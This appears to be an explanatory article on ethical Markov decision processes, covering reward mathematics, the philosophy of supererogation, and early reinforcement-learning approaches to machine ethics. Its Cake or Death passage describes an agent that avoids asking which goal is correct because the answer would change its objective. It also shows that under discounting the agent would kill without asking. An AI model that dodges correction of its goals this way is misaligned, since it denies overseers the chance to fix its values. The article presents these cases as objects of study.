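# Ethical Markov decision processes: separate rewards for keeping norms and for praiseworthy acts

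## Background: decision processes with one reward and with several

An ethical Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that receives rewards for doing its task, a penalty for breaking a norm and a bonus for doing a good deed. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar called the penalty the normative reward and the bonus the evaluative reward. A delivery robot, for instance, might gain points for delivering on time, lose points for shoving a pedestrian aside and gain points for picking up what the pedestrian dropped. It is then unclear whether ethical behaviour means breaking no norm, breaking no norm and also earning every available bonus, or getting the highest total score. The model belongs to machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave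 ethically, but the mathematics it uses is older and not specific to ethics. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik found in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) that machine ethics researchers who work with learning agents most often try to make them ethical by changing the reward.

### One reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Formally, an MDP consists of

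- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$,
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$,
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information about the past that still matters.

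A robot is in a corridor, three cells from its goal. The state is its distance from the goal, and in each cell it can move forward or stay put. The step that reaches the goal earns 20 and ends the run, and every other step earns −1. (These two rewards and the discount factor of 0.7 used below come from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' test game.) Every move succeeds, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1. If the wheels slipped on one try in ten, the transition function would give probability 0.9 to the next cell and 0.1 to the current one.

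A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. It may involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the sum of rewards the agent can expect if it follows that policy, with later rewards scaled down:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots \mid s,\pi\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the state in which the agent starts, and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ the rewards in the order in which they arrive. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the policy "always move forward" has the value

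$$-1 + 0.7\times(-1) + 0.49\times 20 = 8.1$$

from the starting cell. The expectation sign $\mathbb{E}$ does no work in this case because nothing is left to chance. With slipping wheels it would: one cell from the goal, the value of moving forward would drop from 20 to about 19.2.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, describes the discount factor as the value of time. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite. A robot that stays put forever loses 1 point at every step, so without discounting its total would be minus infinity. With $\gamma = 0.7$ the total is $-1/(1-0.7)$, or about −3.3, which one can compare with the totals of other policies. The choice of $\gamma$ can also change which policy is best, even when the corridor and the rewards stay the same. Suppose there were a second exit, worth 5 points, one step behind the robot. At $\gamma = 0.7$ the goal ahead is worth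 8.1, so the robot should go forward. At $\gamma = 0.4$ it is worth only 1.8, so the robot should turn back.

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value. We can find one in the original corridor by working backwards from the goal. One cell from the goal, moving forward is worth 20. Two cells away, it is worth −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. At the start, moving forward is worth −1 + 0.7 × 13 = 8.1, while staying for one step and then moving is worth −1 + 0.7 × 8.1 = 4.67. Moving forward is also better than staying in the other two cells, by the same comparison. With two actions in each of three cells, there are eight deterministic policies, and "always move forward" is the best of them from every cell.

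This outcome is general. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, restate the old theorem that every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same value. This is possible because a policy's value from a given state is a single number, and any two numbers can be put in order.

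Working backwards requires knowing the transitions and the rewards, which a learning agent usually doesn't. Q-learning, a method from 1989, finds the optimal policy by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state, which is its current estimate of what it will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest entry in the new state. Suppose the table starts at zero and each correction covers 80% of the gap. When the robot first steps onto the goal, the entry for moving forward from the neighbouring cell rises from 0 to 16. On the next run, the entry one cell further back rises to 8, and over further runs the effect of the 20 points spreads back to the start. The entries settle on the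 true values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including those that look bad, and, where chance plays a part, makes its corrections smaller over time. The optimal policy is then to take the action with the highest entry in each state.

### Several rewards

Many tasks have more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want to produce power, but farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, and a lake that is too full may flood. A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) keeps such aims separate. It has the same states, actions, transitions and discounting as a process with one reward, but each step returns a list of rewards, one for each objective, so a policy has a list of values instead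 of a single value.

Suppose the corridor robot starts on a charging pad and receives separate rewards for energy and delivery. It can charge once, which takes one step and earns an energy reward of 7. The state now has to record whether the robot has charged, or the robot could collect this reward repeatedly. If it leaves at once, its values are 8.1 for delivery and 0 for energy. If it charges first, it reaches the goal one step later, and its values are 4.67 for delivery and 7 for energy.

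Leaving at once is better for delivery and charging first is better for energy. The MOMDP does not specify how much delivery a unit of energy is worth, so the values alone do not determine which policy is better. Some policies can still be ranked. A robot that idles for one step and then leaves gets 4.67 for delivery and 0 for energy, while charging first is equally good for delivery and better for energy. Charging first therefore Pareto-dominates idling, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, including both leaving at once and charging first. Because Pareto dominance only partially orders the policies, "the optimal policy" is undefined until someone adds information about priorities.

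The usual way to add it is a weighted sum. Each objective receives a positive weight, and the policy's values collapse into one number:

$$V_w = w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$$

Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so one can fix the delivery weight at 1 and vary the energy weight alone.

| Policy | Delivery value | Energy value | Sum, energy weight 0.2 | Sum, energy weight 0.49 | Sum, energy weight 1 |
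|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Charge first | 4.67 | 7 | 6.07 | 8.1 | 11.67 |
| Idle, then leave | 4.67 | 0 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

The ranking is complete again. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls linear weighting by far the most popular choice for multi-objective MDPs. It is practical because a weighted sum of discounted totals equals the discounted total of the weighted sum of rewards. The rewards can therefore be combined at each step, before any learning starts, which gives an ordinary MDP that Q-learning can solve.

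Other ways of combining values break this equality. For example, a designer might judge a policy by whichever objective does worse. Without discounting, two steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0) add up to (3, 3), so the worse total is 3. But the worse reward at each step is 0, so adding those gives 0. Roijers and colleagues point out that standard solution methods depend on rewards that add up, so these methods don't apply directly under a rule of this kind.

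Some researchers doubt that several rewards are ever needed. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If so, every MOMDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP. Roijers and colleagues accept that many problems can be converted, and ask when the conversion is possible and worth doing. The weights on the different rewards may be unknown at planning time. For example, a public transport system might trade travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes from day to day and computing a new plan every morning would take too long. Or nobody may be able to state the weights, as when a new railway line would spoil a beautiful view and the members of a committee disagree about how much that matters. People find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to assign weights to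 hypothetical trade-offs in advance.

In practice, according to Hayes and colleagues, an engineer guesses some rewards and penalties, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They call this a semi-blind process, and it leaves the engineer making decisions that belong to others, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. Behaviour also doesn't change smoothly as the weights change. In the corridor example, raising the energy weight from 0.1 to 0.48 doesn't change an optimal robot's behaviour, but raising it from 0.48 to 0.50 changes the robot's first action. This threshold depends on the units, so an energy weight of 0.3 means little unless one knows the sizes of the rewards it multiplies. If the designer had written the energy reward as 14 instead of 7, the change would come at 0.245.

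### Which policies can win

If the weights are open, one can still ask which policies would come out on top for at least one choice of them. This set is the convex hull of the MOMDP. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ with the list of values $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ belongs to it if there is a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ such that

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'$$

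where the dot stands for the weighted sum. The name comes from geometry, with a twist. Draw each policy as a point, with one objective on each axis, and stretch a rubber band around all the points. The band is the boundary of the hull in the geometric sense. The multi-objective literature keeps only the part of it that faces up and to the right, where more of one objective costs some of the other.

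In the corridor, leaving at once and charging first are both in the convex hull. Idling is not, but it was already dominated. The hull can also exclude a reasonable compromise that is not dominated. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The agent must choose one action and repeat it forever, and none of the three resulting policies dominates another. If the first objective has any weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the second has weight $1-w$, the weighted rewards per step are $3w$, $3(1-w)$ and 1. The larger of the first two is always at least 1.5, so the balanced action is never the best. If its reward were (2, 2), it would be the best for every $w$ between one third and two thirds.

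The same survey gives a mining example in which the weights are the market prices of two minerals. A third site yields some of both, but too little of each to be the most profitable at any prices. If the owner still prefers that site, perhaps to keep two kinds of customer happy, no weighted sum of the two yields can express that preference.

An agent can also randomise, for example by tossing a fair coin at the outset to decide whether to repeat the (3, 0) action or the (0, 3) action forever. With $\gamma = 0.7$ its expected values are 5 and 5, while repeating the (1, 1) action gives about 3.3 and 3.3. The (1, 1) action, which no weights would pick, is therefore a poor compromise once the agent may randomise. In general, the convex hull and the Pareto front coincide if the agent may use policies that involve chance, as *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes. *Preference Conditioned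 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends weighted sums with a similar result, that for each point on the front, some set of weights recovers it. But those weights may not single out that point. At equal weights the coin-tossing policy scores 5, and so does repeating either the (3, 0) or the (0, 3) action, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum has no reason to settle on the even mixture. Tossing a coin is also unacceptable in some settings, such as the choice of a patient's treatment.

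The convex hull can contain infinitely many policies if policies may involve chance. With finitely many states and actions, however, a finite list of policies without chance includes an optimal one for every choice of weights. A second kind of drawing, with the energy weight on the horizontal axis and the weighted sum on the vertical axis, shows each policy as a straight line. In the corridor, leaving at once is a flat line at 8.1, and charging first is a line that starts at 4.67 and rises by 7 for each unit of weight. The highest line at each weight gives the best attainable sum, and the optimal policy changes where the lines cross, at an energy weight of 0.49.

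## 1958 to 2010: moral philosophy separates what is required from what is praiseworthy

The split between a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for good deeds comes from moral philosophy. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, base it on a debate about supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not required. The debate began in 1958, when the British philosopher J. O. Urmson objected to how other philosophers sorted actions.

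### Three kinds of act

Philosophers usually sorted acts into three categories, which *Supererogation and rules* (Feinberg, 1961) lists as duties, acts that are permissible but not required, and wrong acts. As a list of what morality demands, this is complete, since whatever is neither required nor forbidden is permitted. But philosophers also assumed that required acts are good to do and bad to omit, forbidden acts are bad to do and good to omit, and permitted acts are neither good nor bad to do or omit. If that is right, a permitted act doesn't matter morally, like wearing black shoes instead of brown ones, and any act that is good to do is required.

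Catholic theology had long recognized good acts that nobody is required to do. As David Heyd recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the word "supererogation" comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. Theologians distinguished precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which are for the few who seek perfection. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus tells a man to keep the commandments if he wants eternal life, and to sell what he has and give to the poor if he wants to be perfect. The Church taught that the surplus merit of Jesus and the saints went into a treasury, which it could use to remit other people's sins, and this became the basis for selling indulgences. Luther and Calvin attacked both the practice and the theory behind it, holding that no human being can do everything God requires, let alone more. Interest in supererogation then declined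 for centuries.

Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* revived the idea of praiseworthy acts beyond duty, without the theology. It describes a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades, and a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city. Pybus (1982), a critical reply with the same title, retraces the argument. If jumping on the grenade were a duty, the other soldiers present would have failed in theirs, and we could tell them that they should have jumped. We can't say that, and we can't reproach the doctors who stayed at home, so these acts are not duties. They are clearly not wrong either. Calling them "permitted" is true but inadequate, because it puts the soldier's act in the same category as choosing shoes, and the soldier deserves moral praise. Urmson concluded that a fourth category was needed, in addition to duties, wrong acts and permitted acts.

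People who do such things often describe them as required. Horgan and Timmons (2010), in *Untying a Knot from the Inside Out*, cite interviews with villagers of Le Chambon in France, who hid Jews from the Nazis and insisted that they had only done what had to be done. Heyd replies that these people would probably not say that everyone else had to do it too. Susan Hale, who denies that supererogatory acts exist, accepts that the act was their duty, even if they could not expect it of most other people. The heroes' own reports therefore give little support to Urmson's argument, which rests mainly on our reluctance to blame those who do less.

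### Good but not required, bad but not forbidden

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed a more systematic scheme in *Supererogation and Offence*. It evaluates doing an act separately from not doing it, so the three old categories are only some of the possible combinations of evaluations.

| Category | Doing it | Not doing it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | good | bad | repaying a debt |
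| Indifferent | neither | neither | wearing black shoes |
| Forbidden | bad | good | theft |
| Supererogatory | good | not bad | jumping on the grenade |
| Offence | bad | not good | lingering at a restaurant table while others wait |

The description of supererogatory acts in the table does not quite fit Urmson's soldier, because if nobody jumps, the comrades die, which is bad. Heyd considers replacing it with "right to do, but not wrong not to do", which avoids the problem, but "right" is too weak a word for risking one's life for a stranger. "Praiseworthy to do, but not blameworthy not to do" is closer. However, praise is a judgement of the person rather than the act, and we also praise people who do their duty despite great fear. Heyd suggests giving up the pairs of opposites. A definition can mix terms of value with terms of duty, as in "good to do but not wrong not to do", or add conditions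 such as the intention to benefit someone else.

It is also unclear which acts the category should include. Small favours are good and not required, but they are hardly heroic. Urmson came to think this was a serious problem. In 1988 he wrote that he had replaced an over-simple scheme of three categories with another over-simple scheme, of four. The new scheme was over-simple because saintly and heroic acts have too little in common with decency and considerateness to be grouped together. He still believed that nobody has a duty to be a hero.

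Chisholm's last category, the offence, is the opposite of supererogation. Mellema's *Offence and Virtue Ethics* quotes his argument that a scheme with room for good acts that are not obligatory should also have room for "what is bad but not forbidden". Later writers often call such acts suberogatory. Paul McNamara's *Supererogation, Inside and Out* gives an example. Jack does Jill a favour and tells her that she owes him nothing in return. Later, Jill could do something similar for Jack without any sacrifice, but she declines. She had no obligation to help, because he had released her from any debt, but she still seems to deserve blame.

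Heyd doubts that offences form a real category, because it is hard to find any that are as bad as heroic acts are good. Morality can't demand extreme goodness of everyone, but it does prohibit extremely bad acts. This is a good reason to expect offences to be minor, but it doesn't rule them out. A single offence would show that an act can be permitted without being blameless.

There may also be mixed cases. McNamara suggests that if returning the favour were slightly inconvenient for Jill, she might deserve praise for doing it and blame for not doing it, although she would be free to choose. Mellema calls such acts "quasi-supererogation".

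### The paradox of supererogation

Even without offences, the idea of a good act that nobody has to do is puzzling. If an act is morally best, why is it not required? One can put the problem as an argument:

1. A supererogatory act is morally better than some permitted alternative.
2. If one act is morally better than another, there is more reason to do it.
3. It is wrong to do something if there is more reason to do something else.
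4. So the alternative is wrong, and therefore not permitted.

Line 4 contradicts line 1, so no act can be supererogatory. Philosophers call the link between goodness and duty in lines 2 and 3 the good-ought tie-up.

Line 3 fits many ordinary judgements, although it is the line most people would question. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, illustrate this with an example from Philippa Foot. You own a scarce drug. You can give all of it to Alex, who needs the full dose to survive, or divide it among five other people, who each need a fifth. Most people think you must save the five, and the obvious explanation is that saving five lives is better than saving one. If Alex owns the drug instead, saving the five would still be better, but Alex no longer seems required to do it. This freedom has a limit, since Alex presumably may not use the drug to cure a headache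 while a million people die. A solution to the paradox should explain all three judgements.

### Denying that there are such acts

Some philosophers, including Pybus, accept the conclusion. Classical utilitarianism also seems to lead to it, because its basic principle is to promote the overall good, and it is hard to see what could exempt anyone from doing so. Hale argues that all supposedly supererogatory acts are really duties, and that only a conflict with another duty can excuse us from them. On this view, someone who could give their holiday money to relieve suffering must give it, because nobody has a duty to take a pleasant holiday. Fritts and Miller (2020), in *Must we be perfect?*, defend perfectionism, which draws no sharp line between duty and what lies beyond it, partly on the ground that simpler theories are preferable.

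The simpler view, that no acts are supererogatory, has a serious drawback. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz mention a friend who gave a kidney to a stranger. On this view, if giving the kidney was the best thing the friend could do, then the friend only did what morality demanded, and anyone else in the same position who keeps both kidneys does wrong.

Heyd objects that the good-ought tie-up depends on an ambiguity in "ought". "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, while "You ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may be a demand. The goodness of an act supports a recommendation, but a demand on a particular person needs a reason that applies to that person in the right way. Heyd admits that this doesn't explain why personal demands don't extend to everything good. Urmson's practical explanation was that, given human psychology, people could not live by a morality that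 set no limit to duty. His opponents can reply that human weakness is regrettable but doesn't cancel a duty.

### Reasons that favour without requiring

Horgan and Timmons reject line 3. In their view, some moral reasons require an act, while others only confer merit on it, so that doing it is good but not doing it isn't wrong. In their example, Olivia meets Mary, a recently widowed neighbour who loves baseball but has nobody to go with. Olivia has no particular interest in the game, but it occurs to her that inviting Mary would be nice, so she calls her. She sees a reason to call but doesn't feel required to. If she hadn't called and her husband had asked why, she might have said that she didn't feel like it. That would explain why she didn't call, and she wouldn't need an excuse.

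This fits Heyd's view that supererogatory acts are valuable partly because the agent is free not to do them. Some accounts treat them as duties from which most people are exempt, but Olivia doesn't seem to need an exemption. Heyd's clearest case is volunteering. If a group needs someone for a highly risky medical experiment and it would be wrong to select anybody, even by lot, the person who volunteers can hardly claim to have been doing a duty.

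But helping others is sometimes plainly required, as when you could save a child by muddying your suit, or a hundred children without giving up anything. If the needs of others favoured helping but never required it, you would be allowed to walk away. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz think this refutes the idea that reasons to help never require anything. Horgan and Timmons didn't apply their account to dangerous rescues, although James Dreier had proposed something similar for helping in general. Horgan and Timmons's account works well for Olivia, but Urmson's soldier needs a different explanation. Olivia may need one too, since perhaps her reason would require her to call Mary if she were not entitled to spend her free time as she likes.

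### Costs that justify doing less

The muddy suit example suggests that the soldier may stay where he is because jumping would kill him. John Rawls similarly held that supererogatory acts would normally be required if they involved no loss or risk for the agent. For Joseph Raz, the agent is permitted to disregard the reasons for the act, even if they are stronger than the reasons against it. Douglas Portmore argues that non-moral reasons, including the agent's own interests, can stop moral reasons from creating a requirement. In *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, Dorsey (2013) also rejects the traditional definition, and counts a morally good act as supererogatory if the agent lacks a decisive practical reason to do it.

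These views have to avoid a trap. If the soldier's interest in staying alive is weighty enough to cancel the duty to jump, it might also make staying put just as good as jumping, or better. The act would be optional, but no longer admirable. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz call this the shadow paradox. They avoid it by separating three things that a reason can do. It can favour an act (make it a better thing to do), require it, or justify it (make it permissible). If $J(X)$ is the strength of the justification for an act $X$, and $R(Y)$ the strength of the requirement to do $Y$, then $X$ is permitted when

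$$J(X)\ge R(Y)\quad\text{for every alternative }Y.$$

They test this on a case by Joe Horton. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting your arms be crushed, or save both at exactly the same cost. Doing nothing seems to be permitted, because losing the use of your arms is a lot to ask. Saving both is permitted too. But saving only one seems wrong, since you could have saved the other at no extra cost. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz assign these numbers:

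| | Save nobody | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Requiring | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Justifying | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Saving nobody is permitted because its justification of 15 exceeds the strongest requirement of 10. Saving one child is not permitted, because its justification is only 5. Saving both is permitted and is the best of the three, with a favouring score of 10. If the rescue involved no sacrifice, the justification for saving nobody would drop from 15 to 0, and saving both would be the only permitted choice. The numbers are made up, and Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz call the picture overly simple, but it gives the expected answers for rescues with and without sacrifice, and does so without distinguishing favouring from requiring. Only the extra justification for doing nothing departs from the ordinary view of reasons.

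That extra justification is hard to describe as a reason. The fact that a kidney is yours doesn't make keeping it better, but it helps explain why you may keep it. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert compare such permissions to friction, which can't move an object but can stop other forces from moving it. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz suspect that these permissions come from rights that people hold against themselves and can waive. In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit have since turned the distinction between requiring and justifying reasons into a formal logic and applied it to Horton's case.

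### A minimum and a ranking

McNamara (1996), in *Making room for going beyond the call*, approached the subject through deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. His model starts with all the ways things could go, given what the agent is able to do. He calls these worlds. In some of them the agent does nothing wrong, and these are the acceptable worlds. The model then ranks the acceptable worlds by how much moral value the agent's actions produce. For any statement $p$ about what the agent does:

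- the agent must do $p$ if $p$ holds in every acceptable world,
- the agent may do $p$ if $p$ holds in at least one,
- the least the agent can do involves $p$ if $p$ holds in all the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds, and
- the agent ought to do $p$ if $p$ holds in all the highest-ranked ones.

An act is beyond the call of duty if it is permitted but doing the minimum rules it out. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{BC}\,p = \mathrm{PE}\,p \wedge \mathrm{MI}\,\neg p$$

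where PE stands for "it is permitted that" and MI for "the minimum involves". Replacing the minimum by the maximum gives the acts that are permitted but less than the best.

Suppose you have to give someone delicate and troubling news. The least you can do is write a considerate email. A phone call would be better and a visit best, and you may do only one of these. You must pass on the news, because you do so in every acceptable world. You ought to visit. Calling and visiting are both beyond the call of duty, and emailing and calling are both less than the best. The phone call therefore belongs to both groups, which the three-category scheme cannot express. The colour of your trousers is indifferent, because you can reach every level of value whether or not you wear black ones.

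The model also shows that the paradox goes wrong in inferring "must" from "ought". If an act is best, it follows that you ought to do it, but not that you must. McNamara's *Must I Do What I Ought?* therefore answers its title question no, whereas most twentieth-century ethical theory and deontic logic assumed the answer was yes. The model shows that the common-sense view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why any world below the best is acceptable, because it takes the set of acceptable worlds as given. Explaining that still requires an account of sacrifices, rights or reasons.

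These definitions don't mention praise, and McNamara argues that it should be treated separately. Someone who rescues a baby from a fire only because plans for a bombing are hidden in its nappy has done more good than duty required, but deserves no praise. Doing the minimum can also be admirable. Suppose a soldier on guard is allowed to choose between two positions, one slightly better for the camp and the other slightly safer. If she holds the safer one under heavy attack, she does the least she is permitted to do, though she may die doing so. McNamara therefore defines a supererogatory act as one that is beyond the call of duty, praiseworthy to do and not blameworthy to omit.

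He treats offences in a similar way. An offence is permitted but less than the best, and it is also blameworthy to do and not praiseworthy to omit. An act that is less than the best is not always an offence, because a passer-by who saves one child from a burning building is still a hero when an even more dangerous attempt would have saved two.

### Two questions for a formal model

A model may need separate scales for duty and praise, because ranking acts from worst to best and setting a pass mark somewhere below the top can't reproduce the judgements about Horton's case. Saving one child is at least as good as saving nobody, so any pass mark that permits saving nobody also permits saving one. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* (Muñoz, 2021) concludes that supererogation makes sense only if what makes acts right has several dimensions and depends on the alternatives. McNamara's bomber shows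 that the value of what people do can also differ from the praise they deserve for it. However, the philosopher Katie Steele argues that using one moral standpoint for what is permitted and another for what is better only pushes the paradox back a step, because someone who has to act still needs to know how the two fit together.

The other question is whether an agent that does only its duty acts acceptably. In McNamara's model it does, because the minimum is acceptable by definition. For those who deny supererogation, an agent that stops short of the best has not done its duty. Offences make the question harder, since Jill breaks no obligation when she declines to help Jack but may still deserve blame. The answer may also depend on whether we judge a single act or a whole course of conduct. Heyd notes that opponents of supererogation can treat volunteering as a general duty that requires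 nothing on any given occasion. No single refusal would then be wrong, but a person who refused every request could still deserve condemnation for never volunteering.

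## 2016 to 2019: the first proposals to teach machines ethics through reward

Many early projects in machine ethics relied on moral rules that programmers wrote in advance. In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz described a robot that checks a list of conditions before it obeys an instruction, including whether it knows how to do the task and whether the task would violate a norm. MedEthEx, a 2006 program that gave advice on medical dilemmas, was more flexible because its designers supplied only the duties, and it worked out from solved cases which duty outweighs which. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) objected that such systems still need somebody to supply the rules or duties beforehand. A robot with a fixed list of rules can't deal with a situation the list doesn't cover, and it has no way to act sensibly when it is unsure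 which moral principle is right.

Reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, seemed to offer a solution. According to Vishwanath and colleagues, interest in these methods grew after they produced agents that played computer games at a human level, and extending them to ethical decisions was natural. The designer only has to specify how good or bad the results are, and the agent learns what to do in each state. But someone still has to find a reward that represents ethics, and the proposals of the next few years differ mainly in where they get it.

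### Acting under uncertainty about what is right

Abel and colleagues assume that there is one correct ethical reward function, which the agent can't see. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden and the agent only receives observations that depend on it. The agent assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each possible hidden state $s$, and the value of a policy is the average over these states:

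$$V^{\pi}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,V^{\pi}(s)$$

The correct ethical reward is part of the hidden state, so the agent can learn about it as it would about any other hidden fact, for example by watching people or asking them.

One of their two tests is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem from a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong. An agent believes that either baking cakes for people or killing people is ethical, and thinks the two equally likely. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right and then do it. Baking the cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing the three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0.

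| Policy | Value if baking is ethical | Value if killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask first | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent should ask which ethical reward is correct, but in Armstrong's own version it may avoid asking. That agent maximises a mixture of the possible ethical rewards, weighted by their current probabilities, and it can foresee that the answer would change the mixture and lead it to act against its present goal. Abel and colleagues' agent gains nothing by avoiding the answer, because the answer changes only its estimate of the goal.

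This good result depends on the numbers. If the agent couldn't ask, it would kill, as it would whenever it thought the chance that killing is ethical was above one in four. A mistaken killing scores 0, just like a mistaken cake, so nothing in the reward acts as a prohibition. The calculation also leaves out discounting. Asking takes a step, so with the discount factor of 0.7 from the corridor example it would be worth only 1.4, less than killing, and the agent would kill three people without asking. Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, later took up the harder case of an agent that is uncertain between whole moral theories.

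In the other test, Burning Room, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It can take a short route through the flames, take a long route on which the object may burn before the robot gets there, or first ask whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire. At even odds the margin is very small. Under the rewards they specify, asking is worth about 5.35 and taking the long route at once is worth 5.2. (They print 5.7 for the long route, which leaves out the expected loss if the object burns, and with that figure the robot shouldn't ask.)

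Abel and colleagues point out that such processes can be solved exactly only for small problems, so a real agent would have to approximate the solution. They also leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree.

### Learning from what people do

An agent can't ask about everything, so other researchers looked for ethical information in records of human behaviour. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison's *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) observes that programmers can't list everything an agent should value, and suggests that an agent could learn the values implicit in a culture's stories. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), calls the system Quixote.

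Quixote starts with many short stories about the same kind of event, such as a trip to the pharmacy. It combines them into a plot graph, which records what usually happens and in what order. It turns the graph into a reward function, so that the agent earns more by acting as the characters do. Pharmacy World, the test environment, is a small grid in which the agent has to obtain a drug. If only speed counts, the best policy is to take the drug and leave without paying. The story-based reward makes it worthwhile to behave like an ordinary customer. Because the agent follows a reward rather than a script, it can still depart from the usual sequence in an emergency.

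Riedl and Harrison described this work as preliminary and aimed only to prevent behaviour that looks psychotic. The stories also mix different kinds of act. A customer has a duty to pay, but waiting in line is closer to good manners, and walking to the counter is just part of the errand. The plot graph includes all three because people in the stories do them.

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, doubted that stories contain enough detail for tasks such as driving. They proposed using records of ordinary human actions, assuming that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. The records can therefore come from people who aren't doing the agent's task. A shopping robot could learn from people who are jogging or wandering around, and such data is cheaper to collect than demonstrations of good shopping.

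Their method, ethics shaping, adds an extra reward $H$ to the task reward. It compares $P_A(a\mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with $P_H(a\mid s)$, the probability that a human does:

$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D(s) & \text{if } P_A(a\mid s)>P_H(a\mid s)\text{ and }P_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\[2pt] +c_p D(s) & \text{if } P_A(a\mid s)<P_H(a\mid s)\text{ and }P_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

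$D(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are the same. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to 0 and $\tau_p$ is high. The agent therefore receives a penalty for acts that people hardly ever do, and a bonus for acts that people nearly always do but it tends to neglect. The designer chooses the weights $c_n$ and $c_p$ separately.

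Wu and Lin say the penalty is for things machines should not do, such as hurting people, and the bonus is for things they should do, such as helping an injured person. They tried the method in three small simulations.

| Test | Harm to avoid | Help to give | Effect of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | Running over quiet babies | Soothing crying babies | Fewer babies run over, more soothed |
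| Driving and Avoiding | Hitting injured cats | None | Fewer cats hit, about as many collisions with cars |
| Driving and Rescuing | None | Picking up elderly people trapped in traffic | More people rescued, slightly lower task reward |

Grab a Milk is the only example that combines harm and help. A robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 cells to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the room, five of them crying. The task rewards are the same as in the corridor example, so without shaping, the babies don't affect the robot's reward. The room has 48,620 shortest routes, which gives the robot many chances to choose a considerate one with little or no loss of task reward. The robot soothed more babies than the people in the data did, because it learned to plan its route to collect the bonus, while they responded only to crying babies next to them.

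Wu and Lin, however, simulated the people in their data, using random walks that followed ethical rules most of the time. In Driving and Avoiding, one rule put avoiding injured cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars, a priority many real drivers would reject. The tests show that an agent can learn rules that someone has built into the data, but not that records of real behaviour contain the right rules.

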